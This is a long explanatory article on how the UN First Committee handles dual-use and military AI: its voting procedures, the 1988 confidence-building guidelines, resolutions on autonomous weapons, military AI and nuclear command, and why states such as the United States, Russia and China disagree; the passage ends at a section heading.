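# The UN First Committee and Cooperation, Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures for Dual-Use AI

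## What is the First Committee, and what are confidence-building measures?

The First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security. All 193 UN member states sit on it. It meets in New York every autumn, and since 2023 its members have voted each year on texts about autonomous weapons or other military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). When discussing these texts, governments have proposed more cooperation, more openness and more confidence-building measures. A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting the weapons a state may hold. Much AI is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes, which complicates these efforts.

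The committee's official name in the UN General Assembly's *Rules of procedure* is the Disarmament and International Security Committee. The abbreviation, DISEC, is most common in Model United Nations, the student conferences that simulate UN bodies. Diplomats and UN documents generally use "First Committee".

### From draft to resolution

The committee's session lasts four to five weeks, from October into early November, and follows national leaders' speeches to the plenary, the full Assembly. The United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)* lists three stages for the session, which are a general debate, thematic discussions and action on drafts. Delegations set out their positions on the whole field in the general debate, discuss subjects such as nuclear weapons or outer space one at a time in the thematic stage, and vote on the drafts at the end.

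One or more states, called sponsors, write a draft resolution, negotiate it with other delegations and submit it. Other states can then co-sponsor it to show support, but this gives them no extra vote. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the 2025 text on AI in the military domain, the UN's phrase for all military uses of AI, from logistics to targeting. Another 66 states co-sponsored it, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Delegations normally receive a text at least a day before they discuss it or vote on it. The committee cannot add items to its own agenda, because the plenary refers items to it. Sponsors therefore often end a resolution by deciding to put the same subject on the next session's agenda, which is one reason the same titles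 come back year after year.

Each member has one vote, and decisions require a majority of the members present and voting. Only yes and no votes count toward that majority, so in principle a draft could pass by two votes to one while a hundred delegations abstained. A tie counts as a rejection. More than half the membership must be present for any decision.

Any delegation may ask for a recorded vote, which lists how each state voted, or for a separate vote on part of a text. If nobody asks for a vote, the committee adopts the draft without one. Delegations may also put their reasons on record in an explanation of vote, except on drafts they sponsor. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that the committee adopted 63 drafts in 2025, 49 by recorded vote and 14 without a vote, and that delegations requested 160 votes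 on whole texts or parts of them.

A vote can reveal which states oppose a resolution. In 2026, Japan, Colombia and South Africa submitted a draft resolution on the illicit trade in small arms. The resolution had passed without a vote from 2022 to 2025, but on 29 October 2026 the committee voted on it, with 178 states in favour, 1 against and none abstaining. The United States cast the only vote against, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026).

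After the committee approves a draft, the same 193 states decide on it again in the plenary, usually in December, under a different rule. Article 18 of the United Nations Charter requires two thirds of the members present and voting for "important questions", which include recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security. All other questions need a simple majority. Whether a disarmament text counts as important matters only when the vote is close, which is rare. The closest result in the UN's account of the plenary of 1 December 2025 was 123 to 52, with 5 abstentions, on a text against placing weapons in outer space. That was still above the 117 votes needed for two thirds. As in the committee, abstentions don't count as votes, so they make the required majority easier to reach. A resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons passed that day by 118 to 9, with 44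 abstentions, which is 93 per cent of the votes that counted and 69 per cent of the states taking part.

Under Articles 10 and 11 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly may discuss disarmament and "make recommendations" to members or to the Security Council, but they don't let it impose a duty on a government that disagrees. The Assembly does have power over the UN itself. It sets the budget, creates subsidiary bodies and assigns work to the Secretary-General. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), resolution 79/239, shows the difference. It "encourages" states to keep assessing the effects of military AI, but "requests" a report from the Secretary-General, who published it in June 2025. A First Committee text can therefore fairly reliably lead to a meeting or a report, but the Assembly can only urge a state to disclose what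 its army does with AI.

Reaching Critical Will, a civil-society group that has covered the committee since 2002, values such texts for their influence on norms. In *UN General Assembly First Committee*, the group argues that resolutions can indicate standards of behaviour, and that those adopted by consensus show which subjects are ripe for negotiation. It is also scathing about the committee's fixed positions, how little its members listen, and the "resolution-generating machine" that produces redundant texts every year. The complaint is fair about the speeches, but the repetition has one use. When a text returns every year, a government that changes its mind has to do so in public, as the small-arms vote illustrates.

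Several other bodies work on neighbouring ground:

- The UN Disarmament Commission, also open to all member states, drafts recommendations by consensus and negotiates no treaties.
- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 parties, whose expert group in Geneva has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, also by consensus, so that a single party can block an outcome.
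- The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs is the part of the UN Secretariat that supports these meetings.
- The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in Geneva, produces studies and has no say in what states adopt.

### Dual-use AI and the UN's dividing line

Suppose a company trains an image-recognition model to sort aerial photographs of crops into healthy wheat, diseased wheat and weeds. During training, the software adjusts millions of internal numbers until its labels match the labels people gave the pictures. Many of those numbers capture general features such as edges, textures and shapes, and the last part of the model links these features to wheat. An army that obtains the model can keep most of it, train it further on aerial pictures of lorries and armoured vehicles, and use the result to find vehicles for a targeting team. The camera, chips and much of the code can stay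 the same, while the last batch of training pictures and the people who act on the output change.

Dual-use AI in this sense does not fit neatly into the way the UN has divided the subject. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to report every year on the opportunities and risks of AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, the activities of both "are limited to the non-military domain". A revised draft from June, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applied this phrase only to the commitments in the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the dialogue. The adopted text applies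 it to the panel and the dialogue, and adds that they do not refer to AI for military purposes.

The First Committee's side has a matching limit. Resolution 79/239 on military AI "does not cover" AI in the civilian domain. Bruun and colleagues describe the result as a clear separation within the UN between military uses and the problems of civilian AI. Even the committees differ. In November 2026 it was the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, that approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). (That is 58 per cent, enough in any committee but short of the two thirds that the plenary needs for an important question.)

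The panel and the dialogue therefore cover the crop sorter, while the First Committee covers the vehicle finder. When an army retrains the crop sorter to find vehicles, the model moves from the first track to the second, and neither track's mandate covers that change.

### Five things a state might do

Cooperation, transparency, confidence-building, verification and arms control place quite different demands on a government, although speakers at the UN often mention them together, sometimes as if they were interchangeable. One imaginary case illustrates the differences.

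Suppose two neighbouring countries fly autonomous patrol drones along their shared border. The drones plan their own routes, look for people and vehicles, and return to base when their batteries run low. One night, a drone crosses the border. Neither government knows whether the other's drones carry weapons, or what they do when they lose contact with their operators.

If the neighbours had chosen **cooperation**, they would have worked on a common problem or one would have helped the other. Their engineers might have compared notes on how jamming disrupts a drone's navigation. The richer state might have trained the poorer one's operators and safety inspectors, which the UN calls capacity-building. Cooperation takes money, staff and some expertise, but neither side has to reveal how many drones it flies or promise anything about their use.

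**Transparency** requires disclosure. A government might publish the size of its fleet, or a rule that patrol drones fly unarmed and return as soon as they lose contact. It can do this without waiting for an agreement. The neighbour then has more information on the night of the crossing, but must trust the government that published it.

Disclosure is one kind of **confidence-building** measure, and others require no publication. The two border commands could keep a telephone line open, give each other a day's notice of large exercises, or agree that the owner of a stray drone will report it within ten minutes and the other side will hold its fire meanwhile. Each government has to keep to these routines even when relations are bad. Both fleets stay as large and as well armed as before, but the hope is that neither side will mistake a malfunction for an attack.

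**Verification** means that a government lets others check whether its declarations are true and its promises kept. Inspectors from a neighboring state might examine a sample of drones for weapon mounts and compare the flight logs with their own radar tracks. The inspected state has to let outsiders examine equipment it would rather keep private.

Under **arms control**, a state accepts a limit on its weapons. The neighbours might cap each fleet at fifty drones, or agree never to arm them. Each gives up something it has or could have had, and will usually want verification first. Publishing a fleet size of fifty is transparency, because the government can still buy another drone and update the figure, which a cap of fifty would forbid.

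### The 1988 guidelines

The UN's guidelines on confidence-building date from the late Cold War. West Germany had promoted the idea at the UN since 1979, and in 1982 the General Assembly asked the Disarmament Commission to write guidelines. Disagreement held up the text from 1986 until the Commission reached consensus in 1988. The United Nations disarmament yearbook for that year describes the next steps, which followed the usual route from the First Committee to the plenary. Twenty-two states, mainly from Eastern and Western Europe, sponsored a First Committee draft endorsing the guidelines. West Germany introduced it on 9 November and announced changes to the wording on 15 November, and the committee approved it without a vote. The United States joined the consensus but complained that the new wording quoted the guidelines selectively. The plenary adopted the draft on 7 December, also without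 a vote, as resolution 43/78 H in the UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of the recommendations and decisions* (1988).

The Commission's guidelines define the measures by their purpose and give no one-sentence definition. A major objective was to "reduce or even eliminate the causes of mistrust, fear, misunderstanding and miscalculation" about other states' military activities and intentions. The Commission also named four dangers: military confrontation, covert preparation for war, surprise attack, and war by accident, which covers the case of the stray drone.

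The Commission held that confidence-building measures are neither a substitute for disarmament nor a precondition for starting it. They may make verification easier but cannot replace it. The Commission drew up separate recommendations on verification at the same session, according to *A catalyst to spur further positive action*, an account of its work that year. The Commission also said that exchanging information on forces, armaments and activities plays "an important role", and that other states should be able to verify that information where the agreement provides for it.

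The distinction between confidence-building and arms control is less clear. The Commission said that a confidence-building measure might, if circumstances permit, limit a state's military options, though such measures cannot by themselves reduce its military potential. If the two neighbours agreed to keep their drones five kilometres back from the border, they would restrict how the drones may be used, but not how many each side has or how they are armed. Under the 1988 text, that could still be a confidence-building measure. Many negotiators would call it arms control, but the label matters less than each side's acceptance of a restriction on operations.

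Whether a measure is legally binding also does not determine whether it counts as a confidence-building measure. Under the guidelines, states may adopt these measures as political commitments or as binding treaty law, and should develop voluntary steps into binding ones "as early as appropriate". A telephone line between border commands is still a confidence-building measure when a treaty requires it, because the treaty does not take away any weapons.

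The Commission also set conditions. States decide freely whether to take part. They should define the details precisely enough for everyone to judge whether the others comply, and no state should gain an advantage over another at any stage. The Commission thought a detailed universal model "impractical" and wanted measures fitted to particular regions and threats. That is a little difficult for the First Committee, because its 193 member states are better placed to endorse a general list than to write procedures for a specific border.

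The drafters wrote about armed forces, armaments and military activities, and left the Assembly free to develop the guidelines further as experience accumulated. The UN has since applied the guidelines to digital security, which the drafters did not discuss. In 2015, a group of government experts working on digital security for the UN told states to take the guidelines into account. Its report, reproduced in the Cyber Policy Portal, also recommended voluntary measures, beginning with named points of contact for serious incidents. A later UN working group, whose text is in the same portal, found that the 1988 principles "remain relevant today".

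## What has the First Committee said about dual-use AI, and has it been consistent?

The First Committee has no resolution specifically on dual-use AI. Its members have adopted five series of texts that touch on the subject, written by different governments for different purposes. India's resolutions concern science and technology in general, and China's concern the peaceful use of technology. Austria has sponsored texts on autonomous weapons, the Netherlands and South Korea texts on AI in the military domain, and Mexico one text on AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

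The First Committee has no opinion of its own on AI, so the texts it adopts can't be combined into a single committee position. It is a meeting of 193 governments, and the majority behind one text may differ from the majority behind the next text an hour later. Saying that the committee "believes" something means that a certain number of states were willing to vote for particular wording.

### What a vote can show

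A government can vote for a resolution while disliking parts of it. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that North Korea and Pakistan voted against two paragraphs of an Egyptian text on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East, then voted for the text as a whole. On a Japanese text about a world without nuclear weapons, the committee voted separately on 18 paragraphs. One of those paragraphs won 94 votes, with 58 abstentions, while the whole text won 145. At least 51 of the governments that supported the whole text did not vote for that paragraph, so it would be wrong to quote it as the view of all 145.

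The weight of a sentence in a resolution also depends on where it appears. The preamble gives background and reasons, and the numbered operative paragraphs contain what the Assembly requests, urges or decides. Drafters also choose verbs carefully. When the Assembly "notes" a proposal, it acknowledges that the proposal exists, whereas "welcomes" implies approval. "Encourages", "calls upon" and "demands" put increasing pressure on governments, in that order.

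Finally, each text normally has two counts, one from the committee and one from the plenary a few weeks later. The two differ even when no state changes its position, because delegations miss votes. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2021* gives both counts for that year's version of the Egyptian text, which passed by 148 votes to 6 with 27 abstentions in committee, and by 157 to 6 with 24 abstentions in the plenary. A difference of nine votes between a committee count and a plenary count is therefore no evidence that support has grown. Comparisons across years are only valid between counts from the same stage.

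### India and China on technology in general

India brought the subject to the committee in 1988, at the same session that endorsed the guidelines on confidence-building. Its resolution asked the Secretary-General to work with experts to follow scientific developments with possible military uses and assess their effect on international security. India kept the item on the agenda until the mid-2000s under the title "Role of science and technology in the context of international security and disarmament".

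The later versions in that series urged states to negotiate guidelines for international transfers of dual-use goods and technologies. All interested states would help write the guidelines, which would not discriminate between countries. States never negotiated them, and none of the committee's texts on AI has gone as far in proposing common rules for transfers.

India revived the title in 2017 for a resolution with more modest requests. It asked states to stay alert to developments that could endanger security, consult experts from industry and research, and use science to help verify disarmament agreements. It also asked the Secretary-General to report on new technologies. AI is one of several fields it covers, along with others such as biology and space. The resolution was on the agenda again in 2025, listed as draft L.21 in the United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025).

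China's resolution, "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security", dates from 2021. *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai on a foreign ministry briefing, describes the 2026 version as the fourth. China does not submit the resolution every year, and it was absent from the 2025 list. According to the ministry's summary, the new text calls for a balance between development and security and a stronger role for the UN. It defends the right of developing countries to use technology peacefully, and urges governments to promote cooperation and avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations.

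The restrictions are mainly export controls, which let a government stop companies from selling certain technology abroad. The committee approved the text on 30 October 2026, and the plenary adopted it on 3 December. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, on the text's purpose. Guo said the gap between rich and poor countries is widening in technologies such as AI, and condemned abusing export controls and building a technological "iron curtain".

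Guo also said that the resolution had again passed with a high vote, but gave no count. This claim deserves some caution because in 2021 only about 75 states voted for the first version in committee, and more than 50 voted against it, including the United States and most of Europe. The resolution's passing four times does not by itself show consensus.

### Autonomous weapons

In 2023, Austria and its partners introduced the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In that resolution, 78/241, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect and report on the views of governments and other organisations. A year later, in resolution 79/62, it asked for a meeting, and states held informal consultations in New York in May 2025.

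The third resolution, 80/57, came from Austria and 30 co-sponsors, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups campaigning for a treaty. It has four operative paragraphs and orders neither a report nor a meeting:

1. The Assembly underlines that the problem needs a comprehensive approach open to all states, and encourages more exchanges.
2. It stresses the "urgent need" to address autonomous weapons within the purposes of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and to bring more states into that treaty.
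3. It calls on the parties to the CCW to work towards completing "the set of elements for an instrument", with a view to future negotiations.
4. It puts the subject on the next session's agenda.

The third paragraph is the most specific request in the series because it names a product and a purpose. However, it is addressed to a different body, the CCW, which works by consensus, so any one of the states outvoted in New York can block the work there. The word "future" also leaves the date of negotiations open.

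The preamble is even more cautious about a treaty. It notes, but doesn't endorse, the Secretary-General's calls to negotiate a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The same paragraph also notes his remark that the CCW's work is moving in the right direction, which gave states that prefer to wait language they could support.

In 2026 the committee adopted another text on the subject with 163 states in favour, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The parties to the CCW then met in Geneva in November and agreed to further talks, but left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. CNA attributes the weak result to opposition from large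 arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The committee's votes may have helped keep the talks going, but they did not produce the negotiations that the 2025 text had pointed towards.

### AI in the military domain

The Dutch and South Korean resolutions cover every military use of AI, so they are much broader than Austria's. In the first, resolution 79/239 of 2024, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, from design to use. The resolution also led to the Secretary-General's report of June 2025.

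The Netherlands presented the second text to the committee on 6 November 2025. According to the UN transcript, the Dutch delegate said that the strong support in 2024 had encouraged the two sponsors to return with a new draft, which they had prepared in small groups, in open consultations and with a core group of states from several regions.

This time, in resolution 80/58, the Assembly asked states to hold a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026 and "further share perspectives" on the Secretary-General's report. The mandate, quoted on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page for the event, included discussion of opportunities and challenges, "existing and emerging normative proposals" (suggested standards of conduct, whether or not legally binding) and next steps. UNODA had to give the First Committee what it calls "a written factual summary", which records what delegations said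 without committing them to it.

These informal exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026 with states and non-governmental organisations in the room. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, called them the first gathering of this kind under UN auspices. (Klare dates the resolution to 5 December 2025, but the plenary adopted it on 1 December.)

The committee approved the third text on 30 October 2026 with 171 states in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website, reports that the text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The article calls the resolution the first and only one of its kind, which is fair if that means resolutions on military AI as a whole. By 2025 the Assembly had also adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons and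 one on AI in nuclear command.

### AI in nuclear command

Mexico's resolution, 80/23, concerns the systems leaders use to receive warnings of an attack, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces. The 2025 text has the committee's strongest language on AI. According to the United Nations account of the plenary, the Assembly "demanded" that states maintain human control and oversight of these systems, including those that integrate AI, until all nuclear weapons are eliminated.

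Unlike a request to exchange views, this text sets a standard that a state would plainly violate if it allowed software to order a nuclear launch. It also concerns only the nine states that have nuclear weapons.

The Assembly addressed its firmest demand to those nine states, but six of them voted against the resolution: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it. Some of these governments have made their own pledges of human control, so a vote against the resolution did not necessarily mean support for automated launch.

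*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious move towards risk reduction. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) It says the resolution is limited by rivalry between states, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. "Cautious" seems a little unfair to the resolution's wording, but it reasonably describes the likely effect.

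### The votes

The table lists committee votes first, then plenary votes. For the 2025 texts on military AI and nuclear command, it lists only the plenary vote.

| Stage | Subject | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee | Autonomous weapons | 1 November 2023 | 164-5-8 |
| First Committee | Autonomous weapons | 5 November 2024 | 161-3-13 |
| First Committee | Autonomous weapons | 6 November 2025 | 156-5-8 |
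| First Committee | Autonomous weapons | Autumn 2026 | 163 in favour |
| First Committee | AI in the military domain | 6 November 2024 | 165-2-6 |
| First Committee | AI in the military domain | 30 October 2026 | 171 in favour |
| Plenary | Autonomous weapons (78/241) | 22 December 2023 | 152-4-11 |
| Plenary | Autonomous weapons (79/62) | 2 December 2024 | 166-3-15 |
| Plenary | Autonomous weapons (80/57) | 1 December 2025 | 164-6-7 |
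| Plenary | AI in the military domain (79/239) | 24 December 2024 | 159-2-5 |
| Plenary | AI in the military domain (80/58) | 1 December 2025 | 167 in favour, 5 against |
| Plenary | AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 1 December 2025 | 118-9-44 |

In committee, yes votes on autonomous weapons fell from 164 to 156 over three years before recovering, mostly because fewer states took part. In both 2023 and 2024, 177 states took part in the vote, compared with 169 in 2025. As a share of those taking part, yes votes stayed nearly steady, at 93 per cent in 2023, 91 per cent in 2024 and 92 per cent in 2025.

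The vote totals hide changes in some states' positions. India voted against the autonomous weapons text in 2023 and abstained in 2024. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for the text on military AI in 2024, then joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against it in 2025. Yes votes for that text in the plenary still rose from 159 in 2024 to 167 in 2025. Because the totals count every state equally, they don't show that the resolution lost the support of one of the states with the most military AI.

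Large majorities are not unusual in this committee. In 2025 a text on preventing an arms race in outer space passed by 174-2-1, and one on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East by 171-3-3, according to the United Nations list. Those votes have not settled either issue. The 171 votes for the military AI text in 2026 show that the subject is now broadly accepted as committee business, a modest achievement after only three years, but they don't show that governments are ready to accept limits.

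The nuclear text is the exception, with 69 per cent of those taking part in favour. The text with the mildest requests has the most votes and the one with the firmest demand has the fewest, which may mean that support falls when the Assembly asks for something definite. But three series are too few to be sure, and nuclear resolutions often divide the committee even when they have nothing to do with AI. In 2025, the Japanese text on nuclear weapons passed with 28 abstentions and the Egyptian one on proliferation with 29. Part of the opposition to Mexico's resolution probably has more to do with nuclear weapons than with AI.

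Non-military AI has divided states at least as much as military AI. EconoTimes reports that 47 states abstained when the Second Committee voted on the Russian draft about non-military AI in November 2026. The 79 votes in favour came from only 43 per cent of the states taking part. This was a single vote on a draft that the United States and the European Union opposed, but it suggests that the First Committee's large majorities owe a good deal to sponsors who sought support across regions before submitting their drafts.

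### Which words recur

The wording is more consistent than the list of sponsors would suggest, at least in the two annual series of resolutions, Austria's on autonomous weapons and the Dutch and South Korean one on military AI. Both affirm that international law applies, including the UN Charter and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The 2025 resolutions in both series also refer to "legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives". Austria's resolution takes note of the Dutch and South Korean one and states that work on the two subjects should be complementary.

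Some of this repetition is habit. Delegations reuse phrases accepted in earlier negotiations because new wording gives everyone a new reason to object. Repetition therefore shows that a sentence is safe to vote for, but not necessarily that governments believe it.

In 2023 the autonomous weapons text listed the risks of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of these weapons, including to armed groups outside state control. By 2025 the preamble had added miscalculation, the escalation of conflicts, worsening humanitarian crises, and weapons reaching "unauthorized recipients". It now also says that new technologies could in certain circumstances help to protect civilians.

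The addition of miscalculation is interesting because the 1988 guidelines listed it among the dangers that justified confidence-building measures. Yet neither "transparency" nor "confidence-building" appears in the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. The paragraph of resolution 80/58 that sets the subjects for the Geneva meeting does not name them either, although a delegation could raise them under "next steps".

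The committee has no objection to the terms themselves. Five of the proposals in the United Nations report for 2025 have one or both of them in the title:

- transparency of military expenditures
- transparency in armaments
- confidence-building measures in regions and subregions
- confidence-building measures in Central Africa
- transparency and confidence-building measures in outer space

None of the five is about AI, and none of the four texts on AI, autonomous weapons or new technology uses either term in its title. A satellite that photographs crops can also photograph an airbase, so space technology is dual-use in much the same way as an image-recognition model. States have nonetheless written a resolution on transparency for space, so dual use alone cannot explain why they have not written one for AI.

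A more likely explanation is that the work on AI is new and its sponsors have prioritized broad support. A paragraph asking armies to publish how they use AI would lose votes, or at least take weeks to negotiate. This explanation will be less plausible if the structured dialogue also ends without a proposal for disclosure.

The committee's texts do mention cooperation and capacity-building, but the meaning varies from text to text. In the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, their stated purposes are to facilitate discussion, narrow the digital divide and help developing countries take part in the relevant forums. This is mainly diplomatic help, and it offers little to a ministry that needs engineers to test a targeting system before buying it. In China's resolution, cooperation means access to technology and fewer restrictions on obtaining it. Two delegations could both cite a committee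 text in calling for "international cooperation on AI" and want quite different things.

### How far the ambition has grown

Both annual series began with a request for a report. On autonomous weapons, states then asked for consultations. On military AI, they asked for a report in 2024, a three-day meeting in 2025 and a structured dialogue in 2026. Each step built on the previous one and was a little larger. A government that supported the first request had no obvious reason to refuse the second, which helps explain the stable majorities.

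After the consultations, Austria's text passed the main task to the CCW, while the Dutch and South Korean series kept its work within the UN's general machinery, where a majority is enough to arrange another meeting. The second route is easier to continue, but it can go on for a long time without anyone having to decide anything, since a dialogue can fully meet its mandate even if no army changes its practices.

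The First Committee asks governments to do little more at home than it did before. The 2025 text on autonomous weapons does not require a defence ministry to publish a policy, notify a neighbouring state or report an accident. Its strictest instruction is that any weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law "must not be used", which was already the law. The demand for human control in nuclear command goes further, but it is the only one that does, and it came from a different sponsor and passed with a much smaller majority.

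The First Committee has been least consistent on transfers of dual-use technology. The autonomous weapons text warns of proliferation to unauthorized recipients, and the natural response is tighter control over who can buy components and software. But in China's text, the Assembly calls for fewer restrictions on technology for peaceful use.

The two texts do not strictly contradict each other. One concerns weapons and the other peaceful uses, and China objects to restrictions that breach a state's obligations or are otherwise undue. But the same AI goods often serve both purposes. Suppose a government must decide whether to license a shipment of AI chips to a country that wants them for sorting crops and might later use them to find armoured vehicles. It would need to know when a recipient counts as unauthorized and when a restriction counts as undue. India's old proposal for common guidelines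 on dual-use transfers might have supplied a test, but states never took it up. The government could currently cite a General Assembly resolution to support either granting or refusing the licence.

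## Why do states disagree about a UN process on military AI?

Most governments, including some that vote against the resolutions, accept that states should discuss military AI somewhere. They disagree about which body should host the talks, who besides states may take part, and whether a majority may adopt conclusions that a major military power rejects.

The states that opposed the second Dutch and South Korean text in the committee in November 2025 seem to have objected more to the process than to most of the wording. Delegations voted separately on 14 paragraphs before voting on the whole text. According to Reaching Critical Will, five states opposed the text as a whole, but no single paragraph had more than four votes against it, and three had none. The paragraph with four votes against it set the length of the 2026 meeting in Geneva and opened the meeting to companies, academics and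 campaign groups. The paragraph with the most abstentions, 12, concerned international law.

### The United States

The United States voted yes in 2024 and no in 2025, although the text had changed little. According to the Dutch delegate, the main new element was the three days of informal exchanges. The bigger change was that a new administration had taken office in Washington.

Explaining the American vote, the US delegate said that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", according to an automatic transcript of the session (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The delegate argued that the resolution risked leading to a global governance regime with central control over a critical technology and over American forces, and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle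 innovation. The delegate also argued that the United States already sets the standard, because its military was the first to publish a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. The delegate said the United States would gladly discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN.

This is an exaggerated description of a resolution that convened a three-day meeting. But the American complaint was mainly about where the resolution might lead, and that concern has some basis. The Dutch delegate told the committee that same morning that the sponsors did not "presume a fixed endpoint". They probably meant this to reassure governments that were still working out their own policies, but it does little to reassure a government that fears the endpoint. The sponsors' requests have also grown each year, though none has come close to control over American forces.

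The United States then did not attend the Geneva exchanges in June 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, an analysis written a month later, calls the United States the most notable absentee. Earlier that year, the United States had also objected to an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, for similar reasons. The Commission works by consensus, so it could meet only informally in 2026, to discuss its working methods.

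The American refusal has limits. In the speech that rejected the military AI text, the United States also joined the consensus on a permanent UN mechanism for the security of digital technology, on condition that it did not add exorbitant costs. It has apparently also helped to pay for UN research on military AI. In June 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said that the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Washington can pay for research without accepting any political result from it.

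### Russia

Russia voted against the military AI text in both 2024 and 2025, yet it contributed to the Secretary-General's report and attended the Geneva exchanges.

In its 2025 explanation of vote, Russia said the sponsors were promoting an "exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use. The draft required responsible use to be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy, criteria that Russia said international humanitarian law does not contain. Russia also thought the text exaggerated the risks, and argued that AI can make weapons more effective and reduce errors and miscalculation.

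Russia had procedural complaints as well. It did not want companies, academics and campaign groups given such a role. It asked what status the final report of the Geneva meeting would have and who would approve it. It also feared a repeat of the May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where, it said, a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions. The Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost, Russia argued. (The UN Secretariat had estimated the cost of the Geneva meeting at $77,600, so the saving would have been small.)

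According to Just Security, Russia said in a working paper and a statement in Geneva that it did not object to a multilateral dialogue on military AI, provided that the dialogue worked by consensus, was open to all and included every major power. It again proposed the Disarmament Commission as the host and thought that the Commission could agree on practical guiding principles. Just Security calls the proposal perhaps mischievous, since the American objection had just kept the Commission from meeting formally. But the proposal was consistent with Russia's earlier statements. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), the Russian delegate describes the UN's existing disarmament bodies as close to optimal and blames their poor results on Western governments' unwillingness to talk on equal terms.

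Russia is firmer about what the talks should produce. Klare reports that Russia's representative in Geneva adamantly opposed any binding measures. A forum that must include every major power, decide by consensus and avoid binding rules would be safe for Russia, though it could still agree on something useful, such as a list of voluntary precautions.

### China and the other supporters

China voted for the resolution in 2025, attended the exchanges and supported a new UN process. It also says it wants a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. In Geneva it accused the United States, which did not attend, of weak oversight of its AI companies. Just Security predicts that in later negotiations China will be more careful than its public position suggests, because a country with a large army and advanced AI has advantages to protect. So far China has not had to choose between that position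 and those advantages, because none of the resolutions on military AI as a whole would limit what its forces do.

The Netherlands and South Korea want to proceed gradually. Their delegates told the committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing national policies, and that the process should respect both. Egypt, which belongs to the core group of states that helps them prepare the text, wants more than they have offered. In its explanation of vote, it asked for clearer language on human control. It also did not want the sponsors to give the opportunities of military AI the same weight as the risks.

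In June most states said they wanted a new UN process open to every member state. Many favored an open-ended working group ("open-ended" refers to the membership, not the duration). Some of them added that such a group should focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

The supporters and the critics do not form two neat camps, and two disputes over wording illustrate this.

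The first disagreement is over the word "responsible". Mexico voted for the 2025 text as a whole but abstained on some paragraphs, partly because the sponsors used the term before UN members had agreed on its meaning. It worried that countries already using military AI would set the norms for those that were not. Iran, which abstained on the whole text, called the term ambiguous and restrictive and voted against the paragraphs that contained it. Russia called it Western. Mexico wants firmer language on human control, Iran stresses every state's right to develop new technology, and Russia opposes binding rules, but all three suspect that a small group has settled the vocabulary in advance.

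The second dispute is over whether human rights law applies to military AI. The United States, Russia and India all object to applying it, although India voted for the resolution. India told the committee that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that it accepts no human rights obligations there. The difference matters because humanitarian law allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters, whereas human rights law generally permits lethal force only as a last resort. Iran went further and said it was premature to claim that even humanitarian law fully applies to AI. Egypt wanted the text to affirm that international law applies fully to every area of military AI.

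Belarus, another abstainer, objected that the resolution did not define its key concepts and said that states should use existing bodies.

### Why nuclear-armed states resisted the nuclear-command text

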